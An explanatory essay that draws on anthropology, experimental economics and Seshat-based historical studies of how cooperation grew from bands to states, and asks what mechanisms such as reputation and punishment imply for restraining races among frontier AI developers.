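# What the Growth of Human Cooperation from Bands to States Implies for Governing Advanced AI

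## What problem does a growing group have to solve?

Cooperation means giving up time, safety or resources, or forgoing a gain, in a way that benefits others in the group. People cooperate when they share meat, dig a common canal, pay taxes or turn out to defend a village. Other mammals also cooperate, but on a much smaller scale. Henrich and Muthukrishna (2021), in *The Origins and Psychology of Human Cooperation*, point out that human societies grew from small communities into vast states within the last 12,000 years, and at different rates on different continents. The largest states now hold more than a billion people, nearly all of them strangers to one another. Anthropologists, economists and evolutionary biologists have long tried to explain this growth. The question is now practical too, because a small number of states and companies are building AI systems whose dangers may reach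 everyone, and no authority governs all of them.

Anthropologists often sort polities (politically independent societies of any size) under four labels that Elman Service popularized in the 1960s and 1970s. According to McDowell's *Political Anthropology* (2020), a band consists of a few foraging families, rarely more than 100 people, with no formal leaders. A tribe links at least two distinct groups, numbers roughly 100 to 5,000 people, and has headmen who can persuade but not command. A chiefdom is larger and has a chief who holds a formal, usually inherited, office. A state has a central government with officials, written laws, a standing army and a monopoly on the legitimate use of force. The boundaries between these types are loose. For example, a textbook summary from Oxford University Press puts a band at 25 to 150 people. The textbook *Introduction to Anthropology* acknowledges problems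 with the scheme but keeps it as a way to organize a great variety of societies. The labels are best read as rough indicators of how many people live together and who can compel whom.

### The arithmetic of a common pot

As a group grows, it runs into the collective action problem: each party does better by not contributing, but all do worse if nobody contributes. Economists study this in the laboratory with the public goods game. Each of n players receives an endowment e and decides how much of it, c_i, to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by a number r, larger than 1 but smaller than n, and divides the result equally among all players, including those who gave nothing. Player i therefore ends with

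payoff = e − c_i + (r/n) Σc_j

where Σc_j is the sum of everybody's contributions.

Suppose that four players hold 20 units each and that the multiplier is 1.6. If all four contribute everything, the pot of 80 becomes 128 and each receives 32. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. If three contribute everything and one contributes nothing, the pot of 60 becomes 96 and every player receives 24, so the one who kept 20 finishes with 44. That player is a free rider, a party that benefits from others' contributions without contributing. The temptation to free ride is the same whatever the others do, because a player gets back only 0.4 of each unit contributed. Four players who cared only about their own earnings would contribute nothing and finish with 20 each instead of 32.

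Now let 1,000 people play with the same endowment and the same multiplier.

| | 4 players | 1,000 players |
|---|---|---|
| Return to the giver on each unit given | 0.4 | 0.0016 |
| Payoff to each if all contribute | 32 | 32 |
| Payoff to each if nobody contributes | 20 | 20 |
| Payoff to a lone free rider | 44 | 51.97 |
| Loss that a lone free rider causes each other player | 8 | 0.03 |

The larger group has just as much to gain per person, but a contributor now gets back almost nothing of their own contribution, and a free rider does almost no harm to any one person. When one of four players free rides, each of the others loses 8 units and will notice. When one of 1,000 does, each of the others loses 0.03 units, which is hardly worth complaining about.

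This result depends on the players having to divide the benefit. Powers and Lehmann (2016), in *When is bigger better?*, reviewed how group size affects each known route to cooperation, and confirm that for goods of this kind the contributor's own share falls as 1/n. They also show that many real goods behave differently. A hunt or an attack may achieve nothing until enough people join, so the return on one more helper rises with group size at first and falls only later. Other benefits do not shrink when more people enjoy them. In the games described in *Conducting large, repeated, multi-game economic experiments using mobile platforms*, each unit given returned 0.3 units to every member, whether the group had 10 members or 100. Members still gain by free riding in such a game, but they gain no more in the large group than in the small one. Protection from a disaster is arguably this kind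 of good, since one person's safety does not use up another's.

Real players are also less calculating than the formula assumes. In *Large scale and information effects on cooperation in public good games*, Pereda, Tamarit and colleagues (2019) had 1,000 people play a single game over two weeks, with one decision a day, and compared them with a group of 100. Each unit contributed returned 0.01 to its giver in the large group and 0.1 in the small one, yet average contributions in the two groups were indistinguishable. Players began by giving a little under half of their endowment, gave slightly more for a few days, and then gave less and less as free riders multiplied. Daily choices about ten points over two weeks are a poor guide to how people treat taxes over a lifetime, but the result is evidence against the view that group size alone destroys goodwill. Scholars remain divided. *Group size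 effects and critical mass in public goods games* describes three camps, which expect cooperation to fall as groups grow, to rise, or to peak at some middling size. People do seem to bring some goodwill to a large group, but it seems to wear down unless something supports it.

### Kin, partners and reputation

Small groups already have several such supports. *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nowak, 2006) reduces them to short inequalities with the same right-hand side. If helping lowers the helper's fitness by c and raises the recipient's by b, evolution can favour helping when the strength of some link between the two exceeds c/b.

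Natural selection can favour helping kin because relatives share genes. Relatedness, the probability of sharing a gene by descent, is one half for brothers and one eighth for cousins. If the helper loses 1 and the recipient gains 4, selection favours helping a brother, because half of 4 is more than 1, but not a cousin, because an eighth of 4 is less than 1. Close relatives make up a much smaller share of a town of 5,000 than of a camp of a few families. Kinship can even work against the larger group. Henrich and Muthukrishna observe that what we call nepotism or corruption is cooperation on a small scale at the expense of cooperation on a larger one.

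Direct reciprocity is the exchange of favours between two people who meet repeatedly. It depends on the probability that they will meet again, which in a city of strangers is often close to zero. It is also limited by memory. Powers and Lehmann cite an experiment in which people tried to recall whether each of 15 partners had last cooperated. They were wrong 24% of the time, about as often as someone who remembers half the partners and guesses the rest. In a group, a player who stops contributing to the shared pot to punish a free rider also hurts everyone who contributes. Pereda and colleagues give this as the reason why cooperation among three or more people decays over time when it would survive between two.

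Reputation, or indirect reciprocity, extends cooperation further, because people help those they have never met based on how those people have treated others. This works if the probability of knowing someone's reputation exceeds c/b. It also requires a norm, a shared expectation about how to behave that people uphold by approval and disapproval. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* finds that such a norm has to specify both how to treat people of good or bad standing and how their conduct changes that standing. People also need accurate information about each other's conduct. In simulations that Powers and Lehmann discuss, only ten randomly chosen group members could observe any given interaction, and helping was stable in groups of 20 but very rare in groups of 100. Models that hold the error rate constant allow helping in groups of any size.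 Powers and Lehmann think that assumption is unrealistic, but the comparison shows that reputation fails in large groups mainly because information degrades. A group that could easily keep honest records might preserve reputation at a much larger scale.

### Who pays for the punishment?

If these supports fail, the group can still penalise free riders. In the four-player example, suppose any player can spend one unit to reduce another's earnings by three. A contributor who spends 5 units reduces the free rider's earnings by 15, from 44 to 29. Everyone earns 32 under full cooperation, so free riding is no longer profitable. But the punisher is left with 19, while the other two contributors keep 24 each and will also benefit from the better behaviour that follows.

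People who contribute but leave the punishment of free riders to others are second-order free riders. The group could punish them too, but some members would again leave that to others, and so on without end. Powers and Lehmann conclude that the problem gets harder as the group grows, and that the same effort at punishment has less effect when it is spread over more offenders. Many laboratory players do pay to punish strangers, so the problem does not always prevent cooperation. Henrich and Muthukrishna mention that a group can solve it by designating a single punisher, so that nobody can wait for somebody else to act. A state does roughly this when it uses taxes to pay police and judges. It can then also compel people to pay the taxes, which a band or a tribe cannot do.

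### The same problem among the builders of AI

Frontier developers are the companies or state bodies that build the most capable AI models. There are few of them, and even fewer governments have real power over them. Each developer gains customers, investment or national strength by moving fast, while some of the risk, from misuse of a model to loss of control over it, falls on people who had no part in the decision. In the terms of the game, restraint is the contribution, and a developer that presses ahead while others hold back is the free rider. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how all companies then invest less in safety than they would prefer, while their relative positions stay much the same. Researchers who study cooperation have begun to work on this problem. In *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) propose modelling firms,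 governments and users as players whose incentives can produce races, concentrated power or cooperation on safety.

Any joint restraint involves three tasks. The parties have to agree on limits, for example on how much compute (the specialised chips and data centres used to train and run AI models) a developer may devote to one model. They have to check that the others keep to the limits (verification). And they have to enforce the limits by making sure that a party loses more from a breach than it gains. In a small village these tasks are hard to separate, since everyone knows the rule, sees who stayed away from the common work, and can refuse to help that household later. Between states, one task can succeed while another fails. Two governments may agree on a limit that neither can check, or detect a breach but be unwilling to bear the losses involved in punishing it. *Superintelligence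 and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that regulation can sometimes control a race to the bottom within a country, but that this is hard outside the bounds of a sovereign state.

AI, however, has only a few builders rather than a thousand anonymous players, so each one's restraint makes a visible difference to the total risk, which may help. In the formula, a small n makes r/n large, and the dilemma disappears once r exceeds n. With two players and a multiplier of 3, for example, every unit given returns 1.5 to the giver. A developer convinced that its own haste would probably ruin it would need no treaty to slow down. The number of developers could matter for the same reason. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that dividing a fixed pool of industry resources among more competitors shifts those resources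 toward speed.

Rivalry works against cooperation. In a public goods game, nobody loses when another player grows richer, but in the race that Fudenberg and Koh analyse in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a firm can lose when its rival advances. Two firms each choose, at every moment, a speed of development between zero and one. Until a disaster happens, a firm with capability A_i whose rival has capability A_j earns profit at the rate exp(αA_i − βA_j), where α > β > 0. Both firms earn more if they advance by the same step, but if only one advances, the other misses that gain and also earns less than it did before. People appear to react strongly to falling behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development, and falling behind pushed them toward the unsafe choice. Only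 the player who took a risk was exposed to it, so rivalry was enough to produce recklessness without any free riding on the caution of others. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* splits the incentive to race into impatience for early rewards, the risk that a racer imposes on others, and the contest for position. Only the imposed risk resembles free riding in a public goods game, and an agreement that dealt with it alone would leave the contest for position as fierce as before.

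Players in a laboratory also know the multiplier, whereas the builders of AI do not know how large the risk is and disagree about it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a safety threshold rises at a fixed rate, and once the leading firm's capability passes it, both firms face a chance of a disaster that would end the profits of both. If the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium, meaning the only pattern that neither firm would abandon on its own. If the risk is high, the only equilibrium is pacing, in which a firm that gets too far above the threshold pauses until safety or its rival catches up. For risks in between, both patterns are equilibria, and each firm's best course depends on what it expects the other to do. Two firms with identical interests but different estimates of the danger could therefore believe they are playing different games. Pacing is harder to sustain when firms can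 hide new capabilities for a time, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

Much of the argument over whether to race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) depends on these quantities. AGI is AI that can match people at nearly every kind of mental work. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), advocates of racing see a prisoner's dilemma, a two-party collective action problem in which racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. The paper rejects that premise, arguing that racing endangers the racer too, that its rewards may be smaller than they look, and that it makes opponents more likely to race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that officials who could not bear to come second might accept a chance of ten per cent or more that the technology escapes human control. The two positions can both be right,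 because racing may be unwise for each party while officials on both sides choose it anyway, fearing second place more than an accident.

Human groups have dealt with versions of this problem many times, but a mechanism that worked for villagers or merchants will not necessarily work for governments and AI companies. That depends on whether the conditions it relied on also hold among the parties that build advanced AI. Kinship clearly fails this test. Direct reciprocity requires the parties to expect further dealings with each other, and a party that expects a lasting advantage, a lead so large that rivals can no longer catch up or retaliate, may not expect any. Reputation meets the test only in part. The builders are few and easy to identify, so nobody has to remember hundreds of partners, but much of their relevant conduct takes place inside their data centres before any model is released.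 A mechanism may still work without one of its conditions if the parties can find a substitute. Inspectors, for example, could supply the information that villagers get by watching their neighbours, if someone is willing to pay for the inspectors and act on what they find.

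## How did societies grow from bands to states, and what can that history prove?

For most of the human past, nobody lived in a state. People hunted and gathered. Forager camps held about 25 people on average, but their sizes varied widely. Singh and Glowacki (2022), in *Human social organization during the Late Pleistocene*, cite a 1964 survey of nine !Kung camps in southern Africa with 9 to 117 residents each, and Mbuti net-hunters in central Africa whose camps averaged 150. Camps belonged to wider groups that shared a language. Boyd and Richerson, in *Large-scale cooperation in small-scale foraging societies*, report that these groups typically numbered from 500 to a few thousand people among foragers.

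The last Ice Age ended about 11,700 years ago. In the millennia that followed, people in about a dozen separate regions domesticated plants and animals and settled in villages, most with no more than a few hundred people. The first states arose around 3400 BCE, and before 3000 BCE the Mesopotamian city of Uruk housed tens of thousands. A census in 2 CE counted nearly 60 million people in China's Han empire. Today roughly 200 states divide almost all the world's land, and India and China each have about 1.4 billion inhabitants.

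Sandeford, Turchin and colleagues (2026), in *Social complexity promotes cooperation and functional integration in large-scale societies*, estimate that polities grew by six orders of magnitude, or about a millionfold, over the last 12,000 years. That is the growth from a forager group of about a thousand people to a state of a billion. Starting from a single camp of 25 gives nearly eight orders of magnitude, so the figure depends on what counts as a polity before there were chiefs. A millionfold increase is about twenty doublings, or one every 600 years on average, and even that slow pace describes only the largest polities of each age.

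### Size first, then records

Population figures for ancient societies are mostly estimates, so researchers combine them with other signs of scale. Much of this work draws on Seshat, a databank that codes what historians and archaeologists know about past polities, century by century. Peter Turchin and colleagues condensed 51 of its variables into nine: a polity's population, territory, capital population, levels of hierarchy, government, infrastructure, writing, texts, and money. The weighted sum of these nine that best captured the variation among polities accounted for 77% of it, which suggested that societies differ mainly in overall complexity.

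In *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution*, Shin, Price and colleagues (2020) reanalysed the same 285 polities from 30 regions and objected that a high percentage of explained variation can hide a pattern. If points lie along a shallow wave, a straight line through the middle accounts for nearly all the variation among them but does not show the wave. They found such a wave in a second weighted sum, which captures only 6% of the variation. Writing, texts and money count positively in this sum, and government and infrastructure do so to a lesser degree. Territory, population, capital size and levels of hierarchy count negatively. A polity's score therefore rises when its records develop faster than its size and falls when its size grows faster.

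As overall complexity increased, the average score fell, then rose, then fell again. Polities first grew in people and land and added layers of hierarchy. Writing, money and specialised government then developed faster than size, until size again grew faster. Shin and colleagues call the first turning point the Scale Threshold and place Upper Egypt of about 3600 BCE and the Icelandic Commonwealth of about 1000 CE near it. They call the second the Information Threshold, and Susiana, in what is now Iran, was near it around 3000 BCE. The Kansai region of Japan had almost reached the second threshold by 400 CE and had crossed it by 500. By 600 the region had a palace, a national treasury, a formal law code, and a script and fiscal policies based on Chinese models, and its dominant clan controlled much more land.

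A plausible reading is that rulers can run a moderately sized polity from memory and through personal ties, but that further growth stalls until they can record who owes what. Delegation is a related problem. *The cultural evolution and ecology of institutions* (Currie, Campenni and colleagues, 2021) cites Charles Spencer's argument that a leader whose territory expands can no longer do every job in person, but risks creating a rival by giving a subordinate full authority over a district. The solution is to divide authority by task, among tax collectors, land managers and military officers.

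Shin and colleagues suggest that a polity that grows without making these changes may stumble or collapse even without a drought or invasion, because it coordinates badly or loses to better-organised rivals. They point to the maize-growing Mississippian chiefdoms of North America, which alternated between simpler and more complex forms. But succession disputes, war and bad harvests might explain that pattern just as well, and Shin and colleagues concede that Seshat is too small to test their idea. The idea deserves attention in the case of AI, where capabilities may outgrow the means of checking on them, but it is still only a hypothesis about collapse.

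The thresholds are also not firmly established. The Inca, who kept records on knotted cords, built an empire that crossed the second threshold with very low scores on information processing. They were the only society in the New World sample to do so, but that sample leaves out the Maya, the Aztecs and Teotihuacan. The pattern rests largely on a visual reading of graphs. Large polities may also look alike at the top of the scale only because Seshat's variables, chosen for pre-modern societies, have reached their maximum.

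### Rules that keep pace with crowding

Sandeford and colleagues approach the link between size and institutions from theory. They model a society as a network of people spread over a territory, within limits set by energy, human cognition and competition. More intensive farming packs people closer together, so each person deals with more others than anyone can know personally. Rules then have to replace personal knowledge. For a polity of N people the model predicts

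territory ∝ N^(5/6) and complexity ∝ N^(1/6)

where ∝ means "grows in proportion to". A polity that became a million times more populous would cover 100,000 times as much land and be ten times as complex. Population density, which is people divided by land, also grows as N^(1/6). Complexity therefore keeps pace with crowding, which rises far more slowly than the number of people. Data on hundreds of polities supported both predictions.

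The exponents are probably less universal than they look. Hamilton, Walker and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling human sociopolitical complexity*, found that each extra level of hierarchy goes with four times the population on twice the land. Under the 2026 exponents, four times the population would take up a little over three times the land. Hamilton and colleagues also found that levels overlap so much that a larger, denser population is not necessarily more complex. Even a good fit can't show that complexity makes people cooperate, since populous states may have more officials simply because they can afford them.

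If the result holds, it is mildly encouraging for government in general, because the number of institutions need not grow as fast as the population they serve. It is less relevant to AI, because the builders of advanced AI are few and know a good deal about one another. Their difficulty comes more from rivalry and hidden work than from the number of people involved.

### Large projects without a state

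Nineteenth-century anthropologists such as Lewis Henry Morgan sorted societies into savagery, barbarism and civilization and treated history as progress from one to the next. Scholars no longer take such schemes seriously, according to The Conversation's *The origins of human society are more complex than we thought*. A milder version, which took shape at the 1966 conference Man the Hunter, lasted much longer. In this version, everyone before farming lived in small, mobile, fairly equal bands and cooperated mainly with the few dozen people around them.

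Boyd and Richerson collected evidence against this picture. In 1771 the explorer Samuel Hearne saw between 350 and 600 people hunting caribou together near the Coppermine River in Arctic Canada, using long lines of markers to steer the herd. Some 8,500 years ago, hunters in Colorado drove about 200 bison into a ravine, and the amount of meat they butchered suggests that about 150 people took part. Every year the Yurok of California built a salmon weir across the Klamath River, which took several hundred men to cut the timber and about 70 to build. They took it down after ten days so that the fish could continue upstream. In southeastern Australia, 800 to 1,000 people gathered at the best eel fisheries. William Buckley, an escaped convict who lived among Aboriginal Australians for decades in the early nineteenth century, described an attack by 300 men from an enemy tribe.

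Singh and Glowacki describe a still larger project at Poverty Point, in present-day Louisiana, where foragers built an earth mound about 3,260 years ago in less than three months, with an estimated 2,000 labourers and 1,000 people supporting them. Some foragers also had rulers. In the mid-1500s, the Spanish described a hereditary sovereign of the Calusa, in southern Florida, who collected tribute from 50 to 60 villages that lived mainly on fish and shellfish. Singh and Glowacki list settled or partly settled foragers in 34 regions of the world, usually where food was dense and predictable.

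The small band came to stand for all foragers partly because anthropologists could study only the foragers who were left. Farmers had already occupied the richest river valleys and coasts, and neighbouring states had changed the foragers who remained. Some early reports describe !Kung leaders who inherited their position, for example, but this leadership declined after Bantu-speaking herders moved into their territory in the 1920s. Even people in small camps had many contacts. Glowacki and Lew-Levy (2021), in *How small-scale societies achieve large-scale cooperation*, report that a Hadza man in Tanzania can expect to talk with more than 400 other men over his lifetime.

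These cases show that hundreds of people, and sometimes thousands, have worked together without a state, but not how often this happened. Boyd and Richerson acknowledge that they looked where they expected to find examples. Most of the projects also had conditions that favoured cooperation. They lasted days or weeks, everyone could see who was working, and the participants soon ate the food they produced. Many had the threshold property described earlier, in which effort yields little until enough people join. A half-built fish trap, for example, lets the fish escape. Restraint in building AI would have to last for years, much of it would be out of sight, and its reward would be avoiding a disaster. The foragers are good evidence that cooperation among many parties does not always need a ruler, but weak evidence that restraint in building AI can do without one.

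### Small steps up, and sometimes long falls

Languages offer one way to test whether societies tended to move in one direction, even if they did not all follow the same sequence of stages. Speakers of Austronesian languages spread from Taiwan across island South-East Asia and the Pacific. Diamond (2010) notes in *Political evolution* that their societies came to include the egalitarian Iban of Borneo, the complex chiefdoms of Tahiti and the states of Java and Madagascar. In *Rise and fall of political complexity in island South-East Asia*, Currie, Greenhill and colleagues (2010) took a family tree of these languages, placed the known political organisation of each society at its tips, and asked which rules of change along the branches would best account for the pattern.

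In the best-fitting model, complexity rose and fell one small step at a time. The second-best model, which fit almost as well, also allowed large drops. Neither allowed a large jump upward, such as from a village straight to a state. The news report *Societies evolve slowly, just like biological species* (2010) gives two explanations for a large drop. A society might have collapsed, or a breakaway group might have founded a simpler colony on another island, which would not be a failure. Complexity may have risen slowly because institutions that already involve many people are hard to reorganise.

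Such a reconstruction depends on the tree and on the assumption that daughter societies inherit their politics along with their language. Archaeological evidence agrees with at least one result. *The uses and abuses of tree thinking in cultural evolution* points out that the method placed the ancestors of the Oceanic peoples in independent local communities, and that archaeologists have found only small settlements from that period.

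Bae, Shimao and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Stochastic Dynamics Reveals Atypicality and Irreversibility in Social Change*, followed 25 regions in the Seshat data from 3800 BCE to 1800 CE. They described each society by its scale and its capacity to process information, then fitted an equation that gives, for any combination of the two, the average direction of change (the drift) and the size of the random fluctuations around it. The drift generally pointed toward larger scale and greater capacity, but the fluctuations were substantial, especially among small societies.

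Latium, the region around Rome, shows how much an average can hide. Its scale increased rapidly around 100 BCE and its information processing around the start of the Common Era, the order Shin and colleagues would expect. Around 600 CE, as the Lombards expanded and Italy broke up politically, it went through another unusual change. Bae and colleagues also calculated whether each region's history was more probable in the order it happened than in reverse. Most regions had a forward direction by this measure, but Latium had almost none over its whole history, because its unusual transitions nearly cancelled the forward tendency of its ordinary ones.

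Overall, polities do seem to have tended to grow. In their 2021 review, Currie and colleagues observe that the largest polities became larger while the smallest became rarer, which is hard to explain as random change from a small starting size. They suggest two possible causes: people may be more eager to expand their groups than to keep them as they are, or larger groups may have defeated and absorbed smaller ones. In either case, the trend did not protect any particular society.

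### What one run of history can support

The historical record over-represents survivors, which limits what we can learn from it about AI. Large, literate and long-lived polities left the most evidence, while those that failed within a generation or two often left almost none. Even if every lasting empire had tax officials, that would be weak evidence that tax officials make an empire last, because many forgotten polities may have had them too.

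The cases are also fewer than they appear. Neighbours copy, conquer and descend from one another, as when Kansai took its script from China. The 285 polities that Shin and colleagues studied come from 30 regions, where each century's society inherited much from the last, so the number of independent trials is closer to 30 than to 285. Several of the studies also share authors and rely on the Seshat databank, so they are not independent of one another. Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos (2026), in *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, reviewed 127 works of mathematical history and found that three in ten engaged with Seshat. They describe how a single coding decision determined the result of a 2019 study based on Seshat, which reported that complex societies came before belief in moralizing gods. The study was retracted after critics showed that most of the relevant entries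 were missing and that the team had counted the gaps as evidence of absence. The result reversed when only the observed data were used.

Better data would still leave the causes uncertain. Institutions may let societies grow, growth may force societies to invent institutions, or something else may drive both. In the best-supported model from one large statistical test, described by the Complexity Science Hub, growth depends on both farming and military technology. The order of events is some evidence, but an earlier event need not have caused a later one. Historians also cannot test a cause by removing it, for example by rerunning Egypt's history without writing. Bae and colleagues make the same point about their own equations, which describe regularities across regions that each had only one history.

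Currie and colleagues describe societies that expanded and collapsed several times, trying new rules until some worked. That process needed centuries and many separate polities, so that one could fail while others carried on. The builders of advanced AI are few, their technology changes within months, and a serious failure might spread beyond the party that caused it. Even if history had guaranteed that humanity would eventually find workable institutions, that would be little help to people who may have only a few attempts. For the same reason, it is unsafe to extend the trend toward larger polities to a single world polity, as some forecasts do.

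A mechanism that researchers can test separately is better evidence than the millionfold growth in the size of polities, because they can change one condition and hold the others fixed. From the long trend alone, researchers cannot tell whether reputation weakens in large societies because there are more people or because people know less about each other. The models that Powers and Lehmann compared can separate the two, and they suggest that the loss of information is the cause. Unlike the trend, this result identifies a specific condition, so one can ask whether AI developers have reliable information about conduct or could create it.

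Experiments have limits too, because players in a laboratory are not governments, and a rule that works on its own in an experiment may depend on other rules outside the laboratory. Currie and colleagues found a hint of this dependence in the spread of elections. Among countries that speak Indo-European languages, those culturally closer to the United States tended to adopt competitive elections earlier, and the relationship was stronger for elections that lasted than for first attempts. History is most useful here as a second test. If a mechanism works in experiments and in comparisons of real communities that differ in little besides that mechanism, the historical record can show whether it kept working as groups grew much larger, and what other institutions it then needed.

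## Does punishment hold large groups together?

Researchers can test punishment separately from other mechanisms. The economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter did so with students in Zurich. *The Co-Evolution of Fairness Preferences and Costly Punishment* (Hetzer and Sornette, 2013) describes the set-up, a public goods game much like the earlier four-player example. In some rounds, after seeing what the others had contributed, players could pay to punish them, and every unit a punisher spent cost the target about three.

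In one version, the experimenters reshuffled the groups after every round, so players could not expect to benefit if a free rider they punished reformed, but they punished anyway. In Fehr and Gächter's 2002 study, contributions rose when players could punish and fell when they could not. Across three such experiments, Hetzer and Sornette found that the amount a player spent on punishing someone grew roughly in proportion to the gap between the two players' contributions.

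To explain why anyone would do this, Hetzer and Sornette simulated a population whose members could differ in how much they cared about fairness. Those who disliked earning less than others for the same or greater effort came to dominate, and they punished about as much as the students had. The simulation didn't account for the fact that some real players punish people who contribute *more* than they do.

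### Punishing the wrong people, or for the wrong thing

In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran public goods games with 16 comparable groups of participants around the world and found that antisocial punishment was widespread. Many students in Muscat, Istanbul, Minsk and Athens paid to penalise people who had been more generous than themselves, even though they profited from that generosity. Students in Boston, Melbourne, Chengdu and Zurich quickly took the chance to cooperate, according to *Understanding and addressing cultural variation in costly antisocial punishment*. A news report on the study, *Human nature the world over*, states that the most cooperative participants contributed 90% of their endowment on average and the least cooperative 29%.

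In some places, antisocial punishment cancelled the benefit of allowing punishment. Herrmann and colleagues found more of it in countries with a weak rule of law and weak norms of civic cooperation, such as disapproval of tax evasion. Sixteen groups are too few to settle whether people learn to punish contributors from living under bad institutions or whether some third factor causes both. The result does rule out the simplest reading of the Zurich experiments, that cooperation follows whenever group members can punish each other.

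Punishment can also enforce a rule that does the group no good. *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* used a game in which contributions brought the group no net gain. Of the 116 players who could punish, 72% did so at least once, and low contributors still received most of the penalties. In one version, players gave an average of 5.6 units per round with punishment and 1.6 without it. In another, they gave 3.4 with punishment and 0.7 without it. In *Tribal Social Instincts and the Cultural Evolution of Institutions*, Richerson and Henrich (2012) argue on theoretical grounds that the incentives that make people keep a useful norm can stabilise any other behaviour that requires the same sacrifice, including behaviour that hurts the whole group.

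People are also sensitive to the price of punishing. *Cultural evolution in the laboratory* followed groups of ten through successive generations of players. When punishing cost one cent, contributions stayed high. At two cents, they fell at first but recovered after three or four generations. At five cents, they had fallen to a fairly low level after nine generations. A group that relies on its members to punish therefore has a strong interest in limiting what they give up to do it.

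### From private penalties to a common fund

Most people will accept sanctions if they can see that people earn more under them. In 2006 Özgür Gürerk and colleagues let players choose between a group that allowed sanctions and one that did not. *Do institutions evolve like material technologies?* (Molho, Peña and colleagues, 2024) reviews experiments of this kind, in which players also learned how much people earned in each group. Over time most players moved to the group with sanctions, where earnings were higher, and then contributed and punished as its other members did.

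These players had an easy choice because both regimes ran side by side and showed results within minutes. Molho and colleagues point out that real institutions take much longer to show their effects, that people with different interests judge them differently, and that a group can rarely try a new rule unless its members coordinate. They also describe a large experiment in which players tended to set the penalties for breaking with a convention too high, which made it harder to move to a better convention later.

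Punishment becomes an institution when a group settles in advance what counts as an offence, who may impose the penalty and how to pay for it. How the group pays matters most for second-order free riders, who contribute but leave punishment to others. In the four-player example, each player earns 32 if everyone contributes. Under peer punishment, in which individuals punish at their own expense, nobody has to spend anything in such a round, so a member who would never punish earns the same 32 as one who would, and nobody can tell them apart. The number of members who would never punish can therefore grow unnoticed until a free rider appears and too few people are willing to punish.

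Suppose instead that each member pays 1 unit into a punishment fund before the round begins. Everyone now earns 31. A member who skips the payment can be identified immediately, even though all four have contributed to the pot. If the fund fines that member 2 units, they finish with 30, so they no longer gain by leaving the cost of punishment to others.

In 2010, Karl Sigmund and colleagues used an evolutionary model to compare peer punishment with pool punishment, in which players pay into a shared fund for punishing free riders. When second-order free riders escaped punishment, peer punishers did better than players who paid into the pool. When second-order free riders were punished too, the players who paid into the pool did better. The pool costs money even when everyone cooperates, so the group gives up some of its earnings in return for stability, as a state does when it pays its police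 in years with little crime.

Somebody still has to confront the offender, which can be dangerous to do alone. Robert Boyd, Herbert Gintis and Samuel Bowles addressed this problem in another model from 2010. Punishers in this model give up a small amount to signal that they are willing to act, and they punish only if enough others signal too. The model assumes that punishers' combined losses fall as more people join. For example, a villager who confronts a thief alone might lose 9 units in the fight, while three villagers might lose only 1 each because the thief gives in. Waiting for enough others also protects punishers while they are rare. If too few others signal, they lose only the small amount they gave up to signal, whereas in earlier models the first punishers in a population of free riders lost heavily and tended to die out.

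Richerson and Henrich mention another solution, in which people base their treatment of someone in one kind of dealing on how he behaved in another. If a man stays away from the common work, his neighbours can refuse to help him, which punishes him and saves them effort.

### What people do outside the laboratory

Much of the early interest in these experiments came from a theory called strong reciprocity. It attributes the high level of human cooperation to people who cooperate and also punish those who do not, even though punishing leaves them worse off and benefits the group (Eriksson 2017, *Informal punishment of non-cooperators*). In 2012 the philosopher Francesco Guala objected that anthropologists have recorded very little punishment of this kind. Members of small societies gossip about a shirker, mock him, avoid him or move away. Before doing anything more severe, they usually talk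 it over, so that no individual bears the consequences or the blame alone. Laboratory players punish at their own expense partly because the experimenter gives them no other way to respond.

The objection is strong, and the usual reply concedes much of it. Real groups do punish, but they keep the burden on each punisher small, act together and make sure others see the penalty as legitimate. Many villages that share a forest or a fishery also start with a mild penalty and raise it for repeat offenders. On this view, experiments with costly punishment are still useful because they show that people care about free riding even among strangers, but they are a poor guide to how a village or a state turns that feeling into enforcement.

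The best-known field evidence comes from the Turkana, nomadic herders in East Africa with no central political authority. In 2011, Sarah Mathew and Robert Boyd published data on 88 recent raids. A raiding party had several hundred men, most of whom were neither relatives nor everyday companions. Each man ran a substantial risk of death, while people who stayed at home shared in the benefits. Some men deserted or hung back out of cowardice, and their communities punished them with fines and collective beatings. The rules of warfare benefited the Turkana as a whole, about half a million people, at the expense of smaller groups among them.

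Mathew and Boyd concluded that punishment sustained these raids at least in part. They were right to be cautious, because raiders also hoped to come home with cattle, and nobody could observe how the same raids would have gone without the threat of a beating. Even so, the Turkana are good evidence that people can enforce a dangerous duty among hundreds of near-strangers without a state. Enforcement was easier because every man in a raiding party could see who turned back, everyone knew what desertion was, and a deserter had to go on living among the people who punished him.

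Punishment looks less like a quarrel between individuals in larger societies. Richerson and Henrich report that institutions involving costly punishment seem to be more elaborate and important in larger groups, and infer that much of this evolved within the last 10,000 years. This fits the view that growth depended on such institutions, but growth could also explain them, since a bigger and richer society can afford more judges. Punishment probably helped hold large groups together, but mainly after they had agreed on rules and organised enforcement.

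### Could anyone punish an AI developer?

Punishment worked in these cases because people could see a breach, agreed on what counted as one, had little to fear from the offender and had some way to supply the resources to punish. A national government can often meet these four conditions for companies on its own territory. It can demand records, let courts decide what the law requires, and pay inspectors out of taxes. A company can sue, lobby or threaten to leave, but it cannot match the state's force. All four conditions are harder to meet between rival states.

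Breaches are easy to see in the laboratory, where a screen displays each player's contribution. But a frontier AI developer can skip a safety test, or train a larger model than it agreed to, without any outsider noticing at the time. If the parties to an agreement punish on suspicion, they will sometimes punish a developer that kept its word, and a developer that expects penalties either way has less reason to comply.

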